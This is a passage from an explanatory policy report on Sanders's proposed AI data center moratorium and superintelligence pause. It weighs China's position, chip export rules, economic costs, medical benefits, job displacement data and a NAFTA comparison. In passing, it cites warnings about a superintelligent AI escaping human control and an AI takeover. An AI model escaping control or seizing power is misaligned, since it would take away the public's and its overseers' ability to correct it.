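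The risk of a halt depends on how far ahead the United States is. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, was the strongest publicly downloadable model in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the true gap is probably wider.

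The US could keep a months-long lead over China through a short pause but not a long one, and Sanders's moratorium has no end date. Trump's claim that "we're leading China by a lot" is a poor argument against a short pause, because the bigger a country's lead, the less it risks by pausing.

China's progress also depends on American chips, and Washington has tightened its control over them. Export rules already limited what Chinese companies could import, but a Chinese lab could still rent time on Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. Since 19 November 2026, advanced chips have needed a US license if they go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that Moonshot expected the gap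 between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this remote access entirely. Moonshot may keep some access, because the rule requires a license rather than imposing a ban.

The rule makes an American halt less risky because it slows the competitor. But it also supports the opponents' case, because if a shortage of computers would slow Moonshot that much, a ban on new data centers would presumably slow American companies too, though some building might move abroad.

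Thierer's name for the bill leaves out its export ban, which is stricter than the November rule. The ban would cover China, so Chinese labs would have to rely on chips they already had, smuggled chips and chips made in China. That would slow China but not stop it, so the United States could still lose its lead if the moratorium lasted for years.

### Sanders's reply on China

Sanders wants the United States and China to pause AI development together. On the day he announced the superintelligence bill, he wrote in *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) that a superintelligent AI that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem" rather than an American or Chinese one. At his April panel, he compared such cooperation to the Cold War nuclear treaties, which the United States signed with an enemy it did not trust.

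Xue Lan, one of the two Chinese experts on that panel, questioned the idea of a race between two countries. In Pekingnology's transcript, he argues that a disruptive invention could overturn the current order, as has happened in other industries, and that the real contest is a global one to build a safe, reliable and useful model. That is a fair warning against assuming today's leaders will stay ahead, but it does little to reassure someone who fears that the disruptive invention will be Chinese.

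The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's approach a "cooperation fantasy" in a headline. Trump also rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in September, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared fears about AI to the "hoax" of global warming.

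The Trump administration has since moved a little toward Sanders. In October Bessent said the United States would propose a system for it and China to warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on what Bessent called "super intelligence". They are to compare how they test advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, but neither has promised to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The administration therefore accepts that the two countries share some of the danger. There is still no sign that China would agree to stop, and a treaty would need a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

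Sanders's reply also works better for the worldwide pause he demanded in September than for the data center moratorium he demanded in April. The pause would hold back both the United States and China, while the moratorium would begin in the United States at once, whatever China did. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, made a similar distinction. He accepted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban.

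### How much the building boom adds to the economy

Americans are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, or 2.5% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that this building has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. That suggests a halt would do less economic damage than the amount of spending implies.

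The estimate is low because the United States imports most of the equipment. Furman first calculated that by the third quarter of 2026, American spending exceeded its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He then assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The import share is about 90% for computers but only 10% for construction. The extra spending has also pushed up interest rates a little, which discourages other investment such as housing.

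On Furman's figures, 0.3% of GDP is about $100 billion a year, or roughly $300 per American. The rise in AI companies' share prices has added about the same amount, because people who feel richer spend more. Together they have raised GDP by 0.6% and cut the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

If the boom ended and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, according to Furman's model. He describes that as "nothing resembling a recession", but stresses that this is one model. A sudden legal halt might frighten investors more than the model allows for, and construction workers would find little other work, since spending on other commercial building (apart from power) fell 13% in a year.

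These estimates leave out anything AI does to make workers more productive, which is where the large gains would have to come from. Furman believes productivity gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper mostly completed in June, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity appeared small so far, and that a recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI. Most firms were using AI little or not at all.

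Small gains from AI now don't rule out large ones later. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1998 that the internet would be no more important to the economy than the fax machine. By then, an information technology boom was already raising American productivity.

A delay could therefore cost much more than the lost construction alone. If AI would eventually raise national income by 5% and a halt put that off by two years, the country would lose about $1.7 trillion in each of those years, or 17 times what construction adds now. If AI raised income by only 0.5%, the loss would be a tenth of that. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, so opponents can reasonably say that a halt might be very expensive, but they can't show it from the economy of 2026.

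### Medicine that arrives late

If a halt delayed a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year by two years, 20,000 people would die who might have lived. Kimball contrasts "miracles of healthcare development" with fears about jobs and superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, the Washington Post's editors called the moratorium Sanders's "worst idea yet" and wrote that he should "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers". Sanders replied that the paper belongs to Jeff Bezos, whose company is investing $200 billion in AI and robotics. That's a good reason to read the editorial skeptically, but it doesn't answer the argument that AI can help workers.

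One of the better pieces of evidence for the opponents came out in October. Microsoft tested an AI system called MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated patients, and published the results in Science. Instead of getting all the facts at the start, the system and the doctors had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, as they would in a clinic. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results for two sets of cases:

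| Cases | AI system correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% (with reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The gap on the hard cases probably exaggerates the benefit, because a real patient with a rare disease would usually end up seeing a specialist. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary care, and the system still did far better on them. If it worked as well on real patients, many people would get the right treatment sooner. But simulated patients don't forget symptoms or have several conditions at once, so hospitals would need trials before relying on the system.

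Microsoft has already built this system, and existing data centers could keep running it during a moratorium. Patients might lose the next, better system, or enough computing power for every hospital to use this one. *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial, called a national moratorium a "historic mistake" and pointed to the health care, finance and communications that data centers support. Existing sites would keep supporting these too. Both proposals would delay future benefits, and a longer halt would delay more of them.

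Congress could also answer much of this objection by exempting medical research, which would leave most of the halt's effect on other industries intact. Officials would then have to decide whether a data center that uses a tenth of its time for drug discovery qualifies for the exemption.

### New technology and new work

Opponents also expect AI to create jobs. The White House writes of "the creation of new jobs in an AI-powered economy", and Kimball of "newfound entrepreneurship". History supports this expectation. About two in five American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than one in 50 do now, but mass unemployment did not follow. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that hadn't existed in 1940.

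New work appears for two main reasons. When a machine makes something cheaper, people often buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to supply what they buy. New technology also creates new kinds of work, as the web did with web design.

Both effects depend on people being better or cheaper than machines at the new tasks. Tractors could plow but couldn't do the bookkeeping at the factories that made them, so a farmer's daughter could become a bookkeeper. If AI is a general substitute for labor, as Amodei has suggested, it might do the new jobs too. AI isn't yet a general substitute, and its effects on employment so far look small and mixed in the Federal Reserve paper, so the historical pattern may hold for some time.

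Even if it does, the pattern is an average over decades. Farmers who lost their land rarely got the factory jobs. This is Sanders's complaint, and more jobs in 2050 would not resolve it. But the speakers in April didn't mention that a halt would postpone the new jobs along with the losses.

### "But then what?"

In the summer of 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control. None embraced it and about half didn't reply, Axios reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. Only Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, offered much criticism, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

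Emanuel asked how the country would use a pause. His own answer was to reform permits and make the big technology companies pay for upgrades to the energy system. This plan deals with electricity and would not help people who lose their jobs to AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a similar question about the AI development pause: "Pause to do what?" He argued that stopping now could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). This might happen, for example, if companies kept adding computers during the pause and then trained much more powerful models as soon as it ended, leaving researchers less time to react. A data center moratorium would reduce that particular danger by stopping companies from adding those computers.

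Some of Sanders's allies think his critics haven't read the bill. Science and Power's *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill* calls it "brimful of good ideas" and complains that even Jacobin, a socialist magazine, dismissed it. The bill's conditions partly answer Emanuel, but Sanders has no plan for preventing displacement as detailed as his June proposal for sharing the companies' wealth.

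Emanuel's question is a good reason to write the plan before the halt starts, or at least to set a deadline for Congress to have one. It is a weaker reason to keep building, because the administration's framework includes nothing for displaced workers beyond training and research.

Politicians closer to the voters have preferred halts with a time limit. New York passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed one of the same length. In February Khanna had wanted to steer AI while construction continued, but he later told Axios that he supported a pause on building in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. A one-year limit caps the cost of delay and makes it much harder for China to catch up in the meantime. It also gives the companies less reason to accept Sanders's conditions, because they could wait for it to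 expire.

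## How many jobs AI is displacing, and how soon

The speed at which AI is taking jobs partly determines whether workers need a pause and how long it would have to last. The figures people quote measure different things. Forecasts are opinions about the future. Exposure estimates count the work that AI could do, whether or not any employer uses it that way. Only payroll records, surveys and layoff notices measure jobs already lost.

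Sanders's best-known figure, nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, combines an estimate of how many jobs are exposed to AI with a deadline. The measured losses are far smaller. By December 2026 the United States had seen no mass displacement, but employment had weakened among young people in the kinds of work that AI does well, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

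| Who | Forecast | Made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI could replace all white-collar work in 12 to 18 months | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% in one to five years | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Jim Farley, Ford | AI could eliminate half of all US white-collar jobs within a decade | June 2025 | 2035 |
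| Bernie Sanders | Manufacturing jobs will be gone in ten years | 2026 | 2036 |
| Elon Musk | "Probably none of us will have a job" | 2024 | None given |

The wording of the Amodei, Farley and Musk forecasts comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Those staff work for Sanders, the committee's senior minority member.

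The fastest version of Amodei's forecast was wrong, but only the earliest date in his range has passed. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). For it to reach even 10% by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work than now.

Suleyman's deadline is next, and office jobs would have to disappear very quickly to meet it. Among Americans aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4% in the year to November. He might still be right about the technology, since an AI model may be able to do a job long before an employer reorganizes the work around it. Suleyman and Amodei both sell AI to employers, so they benefit from describing it as powerful. But Farley, whose company buys AI, made much the same prediction.

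Executives give smaller numbers when they talk to investors about their own staff. JPMorgan Chase expected its operations workforce to shrink by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. Amazon expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce "in the next few years", but said it was hard to know by how much. Procter & Gamble plans to cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20 to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one of the reasons, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). These cuts are serious for the people in those departments, but a bank can usually shrink a department by 10% over five years without layoffs, because more than 10% of the staff will leave in that time anyway.

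### Where "nearly 100 million" comes from

Sanders published his staff's report in October 2025. The staff had asked ChatGPT which jobs AI and automation could replace. They describe the method in four steps:

1. They took the federal government's catalog of occupations, O*NET, which breaks jobs down into tasks. It had detailed tasks for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate every task. It had to decide whether AI or automated machines could do the task fully within ten years, partly, only with a human involved, or not at all.
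3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, and counted its core tasks twice as heavily as its supplemental ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

The model's estimates added up to 97 million lost jobs. The largest loss was among fast-food and counter workers, at 3.3 million jobs, or 89% of the occupation. The estimated losses were 64% for accountants, 54% for software developers and 40% for registered nurses.

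The fourth step is the weakest. Suppose 100,000 receptionists have two core tasks, answering the phone and greeting visitors, and two supplemental ones, sorting mail and ordering supplies. The model rates the phone and the mail as fully automatable, the supplies as half automatable, and greeting visitors as not automatable at all. With core tasks counted twice, the score is 58%. (The staff's description doesn't give the value of each rating, so the one-half is a guess.) On that basis, 58,000 receptionists lose their jobs. But an office with one receptionist must either keep her or let her go, and it still needs somebody to greet visitors, so it might keep her and give her other work. A hotel chain with 40 receptionists, however, might well manage with 17.

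Which of these happens depends on things the ratings leave out, such as what the machine costs, whether customers accept it, what the law allows, and whether cheaper service brings in more business. The ratings are also only GPT-4.1's guesses about technology ten years away. A newer model or a differently worded question might have produced a very different total.

The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had all the limitations of ChatGPT. They called the result one potential future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, was less cautious. It said AI could replace "up to 97 million jobs", which makes the figure sound like the top of a range, although the method produced only one number.

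Some of the report's company examples are also weaker than they look. Its summary pairs UnitedHealth Group's plan to cut at least 30,000 jobs through buyouts with a claim that AI "will direct over half of our calls". The full quotation, which appears later in the report, says that AI will direct the calls "to the best resource". This describes routing calls, which people may still have to answer.

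The ratings are probably a reasonable guide to which occupations AI will affect most, though they can't be used to predict how many people will lose their jobs or when. The staff adapted their method from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, published in Science in 2024. Economists now use that study's ratings to sort occupations into groups, then look at how employment has changed in each.

### Set beside ordinary layoffs

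The staff's figure of 97 million jobs, spread evenly over ten years, comes to 9.7 million a year. American employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). If every lost job meant an additional layoff, the annual total would rise by nearly half.

That comparison makes the figure sound milder than it is. Most people who lose a job in an ordinary year find another one. Employers hired 63.0 million people in 2025 while 62.8 million left or lost their jobs, so the total number of jobs hardly changed. The 97 million jobs in the staff's estimate would be gone for good, and the estimate includes no new jobs to replace them. That loss is equal to about 59% of the number of people now working in the United States.

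Employers could also eliminate the staff's figure of 9.7 million jobs a year without laying anyone off. About 38 million Americans quit their jobs in 2025, and leaving one in four of those positions empty would have been enough. Displacement on that scale might therefore show up as weak hiring while layoffs stayed low.

Neither sign has appeared in the national totals. Employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). That was the same as in January and a little below the monthly average for 2025. They hired 5.4 million people that month, slightly more than in January. If AI had been eliminating jobs at the staff's average rate since the report came out, more than 10 million jobs would have disappeared by November. Employment fell by about 120,000 over the year. But the staff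 didn't claim that the losses would be spread evenly, and they could still come late in the decade.

### Low unemployment, with a smaller workforce

The November unemployment rate was half a percentage point lower than a year earlier, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explained that the latest fall happened for what economists call the wrong reason. People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

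Unemployment would have been about 5.1% if the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed at its November 2025 level and the extra people had all been looking. AI could in principle have caused some of the decline in that share. For example, a 58-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job to a program and retires early isn't counted as unemployed.

The details don't fit that explanation very well. Most of the drop in participation had happened by January, and there has been little change since, although AI became much more capable over the year. The Bureau also counts discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there are none for them. There were only 328,000 in November, 120,000 fewer than the month before. An aging population and lower immigration are more likely reasons for a smaller workforce.

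Some AI-exposed industries have lost jobs. Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. But *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that finance and insurance companies had 162,000 more openings in October than in September, and that professional and business services had 108,000 more. Irwin noted that these fields seem to be among the most vulnerable to AI. However, openings are weaker evidence than they used to be, because AI makes it easy to write and post advertisements for jobs that employers may not be in a hurry to fill.

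### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts, about 21% of all the cuts they announced. They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The total attributed to AI since 2023 is 214,218.

Government surveys suggest that employers laid off or discharged roughly 18 million people in those 11 months, so the cuts blamed on AI amount to less than 1% of the total. AI would have to eliminate jobs at more than 60 times the rate of those cuts to reach the staff's figure of 97 million.

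The count also jumped from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. A handful of company announcements would produce a jump like that, but a steady replacement of workers by machines would not. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of the November figure. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most of any industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If so, the November count includes many jobs that the company will cut gradually up to 2030.

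The figures could be too high or too low. Challenger records the reasons employers give and doesn't check whether AI was the cause. A company that has lost customers may prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, said that the mass replacement of workers people talk about was not visible in the labor data. But the figures could also be too low, because most layoffs are never publicly announced and employers that simply stop hiring have no layoffs to announce.

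The list of industries may be the most informative part of the November report. Earlier in the year, technology companies made most of the announcements that mentioned AI. In November, many consumer products companies and insurers mentioned it too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis, and Allstate named AI as a factor in its cuts. The sector's total for the year is only 13,921, but processing claims is the kind of routine office work that forecasters have worried about.

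### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for employers of more than 26 million Americans, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, mainly using ratings from the 2024 study that Sanders's staff adapted, then compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

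The sample showed no sign of mass displacement among workers as a whole. Employment grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. For every 100 who had jobs in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, there were 110. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. That shortfall had grown by four percentage points since July 2025, when it was 15%. The first version of the study, published that August, gave a figure of 13%, but it used a different method. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

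Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and the share of young workers leaving exposed jobs fell. Strictly speaking, most of these young people weren't displaced, because they never had the job. This also explains how layoffs can be near a historic low while new graduates struggle. The government's unemployment rate for graduates covers people aged 25 and over, so it excludes most of the group in the study.

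Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to study how people use AI in each occupation. Some users hand over a whole task, such as writing a program, while others use the model to help them do the task themselves. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and didn't fall in the same way where they mostly use it for help. This is some of the study's strongest evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates or a general slump in hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The economists suggest that AI is good at what people learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and less good at what people learn from years of practice.

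Critics objected to the findings as soon as the first version came out, as Fortune (2026) recounted. The main alternative explanation is education. Jobs with high exposure to AI tend to require a degree, so a bad market for graduates in general could look like an effect of AI. The study tests this by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusting for other differences between them:

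| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains very little. Education accounts for about half. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. But AI may be affecting graduates by doing the work they trained for, in which case adjusting for education removes part of that effect. The economists also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

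They acknowledge two other problems. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged for a while around the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the ADP sample has more large firms and more AI-exposed occupations than the country as a whole. They describe the results as early warnings, not proof that AI is the cause. But they also cite other research that found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, and suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, which would be closer to real displacement.

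Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would be much smaller than the forecasts. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore come to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. The same share of all US jobs would be fewer than 2 million in just over three and a half years, or about half a million a year, compared with 9.7 million a year in the Senate staff's report.

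The shortfall's growth is more worrying than its current size. If it kept growing at the rate seen between July 2025 and June 2026, it would reach around 36% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's range. That would still be less than half, but close enough that his forecast doesn't look absurd for this age group. The Stanford economists make no such prediction, and a straight-line projection is crude when AI is improving quickly.

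### Trucks, warehouses and factories

The speakers in April were as worried about drivers and factory workers as about office staff. There is less evidence about job displacement in driving and factory work, because a robot has to be built, paid for and installed, while a company can give its whole staff a chatbot in an afternoon.

Sanders's staff estimated that driverless trucks could replace about 1 million heavy-truck drivers, or 47% of the total, in ten years. The companies that make the technology present it as a way to spend less on drivers. In presentations the staff collected, Kodiak lists rising driver wages as "the problem", and Aurora advertises "no workers compensation".

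Aurora also says it can cut its customers' driver costs by about 24 to 40%, far less than the 80 to 90% of labor costs that Sanders has said companies could save. The saving is probably smaller because a trucking company that replaces a driver has to pay Aurora instead. This gives companies less reason to switch quickly, though 24% would still be a lot of money in an industry where companies compete mainly on price.

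Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, is campaigning against them. But national figures don't yet show drivers losing work on a large scale. Transportation companies announced 45,685 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, but Challenger's figures for the industry don't show how many were related to automation. Employment in transportation and warehousing fell by 13,000 in November. Couriers and messengers lost 22,000 jobs that month after gaining 18,000 in October, which looks more like the usual swings in parcel delivery before Christmas than the effect of automation.

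The evidence that machines save labor is clearer in warehouses. United Parcel Service told investors that in the last quarter of 2024 it had delivered as many packages as a year earlier with 3 million fewer hours of work, and credited technology and automation. Those hours equal the work of nearly 6,000 full-time employees. Walmart said that machines handled more than half the volume in its fulfillment centers, twice as much as the year before. According to the Senate staff, Walmart cut 70,000 jobs in five years while its revenue grew by $150 billion. Not all of those jobs went to machines, but a company that grew that much would once have expected to add jobs.

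Manufacturing employment has recently moved in the opposite direction from Sanders's forecast, rising by 117,000 between December 2025 and November 2026. To eliminate the country's 12 million or more manufacturing jobs in ten years, employers would have to cut over a million a year. Rainey attributes the recent growth partly to investment in AI, and the Bureau's figures support this, since makers of semiconductors, metals and machinery were all adding workers in November. The factory jobs that the AI boom is helping to create depend on the construction continuing, and some of the machinery these workers make may later replace other workers.

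The longer history of automation supports Sanders better than the past year does. His staff cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades, as workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries fell behind everyone else. They also found that from 1987 to 2016 automation eliminated work faster than new kinds of work appeared, the reverse of the earlier pattern. That weakens the opponents' claim that new jobs always replace old ones. But unemployment was below 5% at the end of that period. Most of the workers who lost routine jobs to machines found other work, and the harm was mainly lower pay.

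## Whether AI resembles NAFTA

Job losses that look small nationally can ruin particular towns. Shawn Fain was thinking of such towns on 16 April when he compared AI with NAFTA, which removed most tariffs within North America. The United States already had nearly tariff-free trade with Canada, so the dispute over NAFTA was about Mexico, where wages were much lower.

### Fain's argument

In the passages the Miami Herald printed, Fain's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

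1. NAFTA's supporters promised workers millions of jobs and higher living standards, with retraining for people who lost out.
2. Instead, NAFTA destroyed millions of jobs and thousands of communities. It left behind the Rust Belt and a working class "ready to burn it all down".
3. The "same greedy corporate power brokers" now want workers to believe that AI will be good for them.
4. Workers therefore shouldn't accept AI on the strength of such promises. If it only wipes out the jobs that NAFTA left, "it's a nonstarter".

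Fain's argument is about trust. For him to be right, the old promises must have failed as badly as he says and the new ones must resemble them, but AI doesn't have to work like a trade agreement.

He also made a point about dignity. In the preamble to the UAW's *Constitution of the International Union* (2022), the union complains that management designs work to make the worker "an adjunct to the tool rather than its master". Shapero quoted Fain applying the line to AI: "We will not be made an adjunct to the tool of AI." Suppose an inspector at a parts plant used to decide which parts to reject, and now holds each one up to a camera and follows the instructions on the screen. She has the same job and the same pay, but Fain would say she has lost something important. The history of NAFTA can't settle that complaint, because the agreement changed where companies made things more than who was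 in charge of the work.

### How many jobs NAFTA cost

Fain exaggerates the promise somewhat. President Bill Clinton, who got NAFTA through Congress, spoke of a million new jobs in five years. In a well-known forecast, the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott predicted 170,000. But NAFTA's supporters were very confident. In September 1993 the White House released a letter from 283 economists, 12 of them Nobel laureates, who said that fears of an exodus of jobs to Mexico were "without basis".

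The forecasters expected the United States to run a growing trade surplus with Mexico, but by 2010 it had a deficit of $97.2 billion. In *Heading South*, a paper for the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute, Scott (2011) estimated the deficit's effect on American jobs, using a model of how many workers each of 202 industries needs to produce a given value of goods. By his count, exports to Mexico supported 791,900 American jobs in 2010, while imports replaced goods that 1,474,800 Americans could have made. The difference is 682,900 jobs, about 415,000 of them in manufacturing.

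*NAFTA's Cautionary Tale*, an earlier paper by Scott and Ratner from the same institute, gave a total of just over a million by 2004. That figure included Canada, and Scott later found that the deficit with Canada in non-oil goods had almost disappeared.

Scott assumes that Americans would otherwise have made the imported goods, and he attributes the whole deficit to the period after NAFTA without showing that NAFTA caused it. The collapse of the peso in December 1994 also made Mexican goods cheaper. "Displaced" does not mean permanently out of work. Scott describes only 116,400 of the jobs, those displaced between 2007 and 2010, as likely losses to the economy as a whole, because the labor market was weak in those years. Many of the other workers presumably found other work, often at lower pay.

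The Congressional Research Service's *The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (2017) concluded that the agreement caused neither the huge job losses its critics feared nor the large gains its supporters predicted. Trade with Mexico equaled only 1.4% of American GDP in 1994, so even a big change in that trade could have little effect on the whole economy. The service cited a US International Trade Commission review that found "little to no change" in total employment. According to the backgrounder *NAFTA's Economic Impact*, the Peterson Institute, a think tank that favors freer trade, took a position between the critics and supporters in 2014, estimating a net loss of about 15,000 jobs a year.

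These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Scott's total averages about 40,000 jobs a year, a tiny fraction of ordinary layoffs. A loss that size would barely show in national employment figures, especially if most of the people affected found other work.

None of the estimates supports Fain's claim that NAFTA destroyed millions of jobs. In its campaign for a new trade deal, the UAW quotes him as saying that the country has lost 5 million manufacturing jobs and 90,000 plants "since NAFTA". But those years also included a surge in Chinese imports, two deep recessions and a lot of automation. Scott's estimate for manufacturing, which stops at 2010, is about a twelfth of Fain's figure.

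### What happened in the exposed towns

Fain's claims about communities are better supported. McLaren and Hakobyan (2010), in *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA*, compared wages in the 1990 and 2000 censuses across 543 areas covering the country. They scored how much each area stood to lose by averaging the tariffs that protected its industries in 1990, giving more weight to industries with more local workers and to goods that Mexico was good at exporting. The second weight is needed because a tariff on something Mexico doesn't sell doesn't protect local workers from Mexican competition.

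Suppose a county has 1,000 people making clothes and 1,000 making machinery. The tariff on clothes is 20% and the tariff on machinery is 2%. If clothes get a weight of 2 because Mexico is strong in them, and machinery gets a weight of 0.5 because Mexico is weak in it, the county's score is 16.4%. A simple average would be 11%.

The effects on wages were large for some workers. In the most vulnerable areas that lost their tariffs quickly, wage growth for workers who had not finished high school was as much as 8 percentage points lower over the decade than in areas with no protection to lose. In the industries that had been most protected, the shortfall reached 16 points. A diner worker in a South Carolina shoe town would have suffered too, because people from the factory would have competed for jobs like hers. College graduates saw little effect, and McLaren and Hakobyan estimated that the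 effect on the average American worker was close to zero.

In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2021), Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues used a similar exposure score to track employment year by year in 2,924 counties, home to 98% of the population. By 2000, employment in the most exposed quarter of counties had fallen about 5 to 8% relative to the least exposed quarter. The published version put the gap at roughly 6%, according to the American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024). That meant about two or three fewer jobs for every 100 working-age residents.

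Choi and colleagues found no drop in the population of the exposed counties despite the lost jobs, and could rule out one larger than about 1.5% by 2000. Economists had expected workers to move to where the jobs were, but these workers mostly stayed.

#### Telling NAFTA apart from machines and China

Factories were also automating in the 1990s, and imports from China were growing. Differences in tariffs make it possible to separate NAFTA's effect from these other causes. For example, one town might sew shirts behind a high tariff while another makes a product with no tariff. If factories in both towns buy labor-saving machines at the same rate, but only the shirt town loses its protection in 1994, the machines can't explain why its employment then falls behind the other town's.

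The timing also points to NAFTA. The agreement eliminated half the tariffs on Mexican goods in its first year and nearly all of them by 2000. The exposed counties kept pace with the others from the mid-1980s to 1993 and began to fall behind in 1994. Automation had no such starting date, and the main surge in Chinese imports came about eight years after NAFTA.

Choi and colleagues also adjusted for each county's exposure to Chinese competition, which made little difference. Textile towns often competed with both Mexico and China, but across counties the overlap was fairly weak. The researchers adjusted separately for dependence on manufacturing and for the share of adults with a degree, in case such counties would have done worse anyway. Adjusting for education reduced the estimate most, but their lowest estimate of the gap was still nearly 4%.

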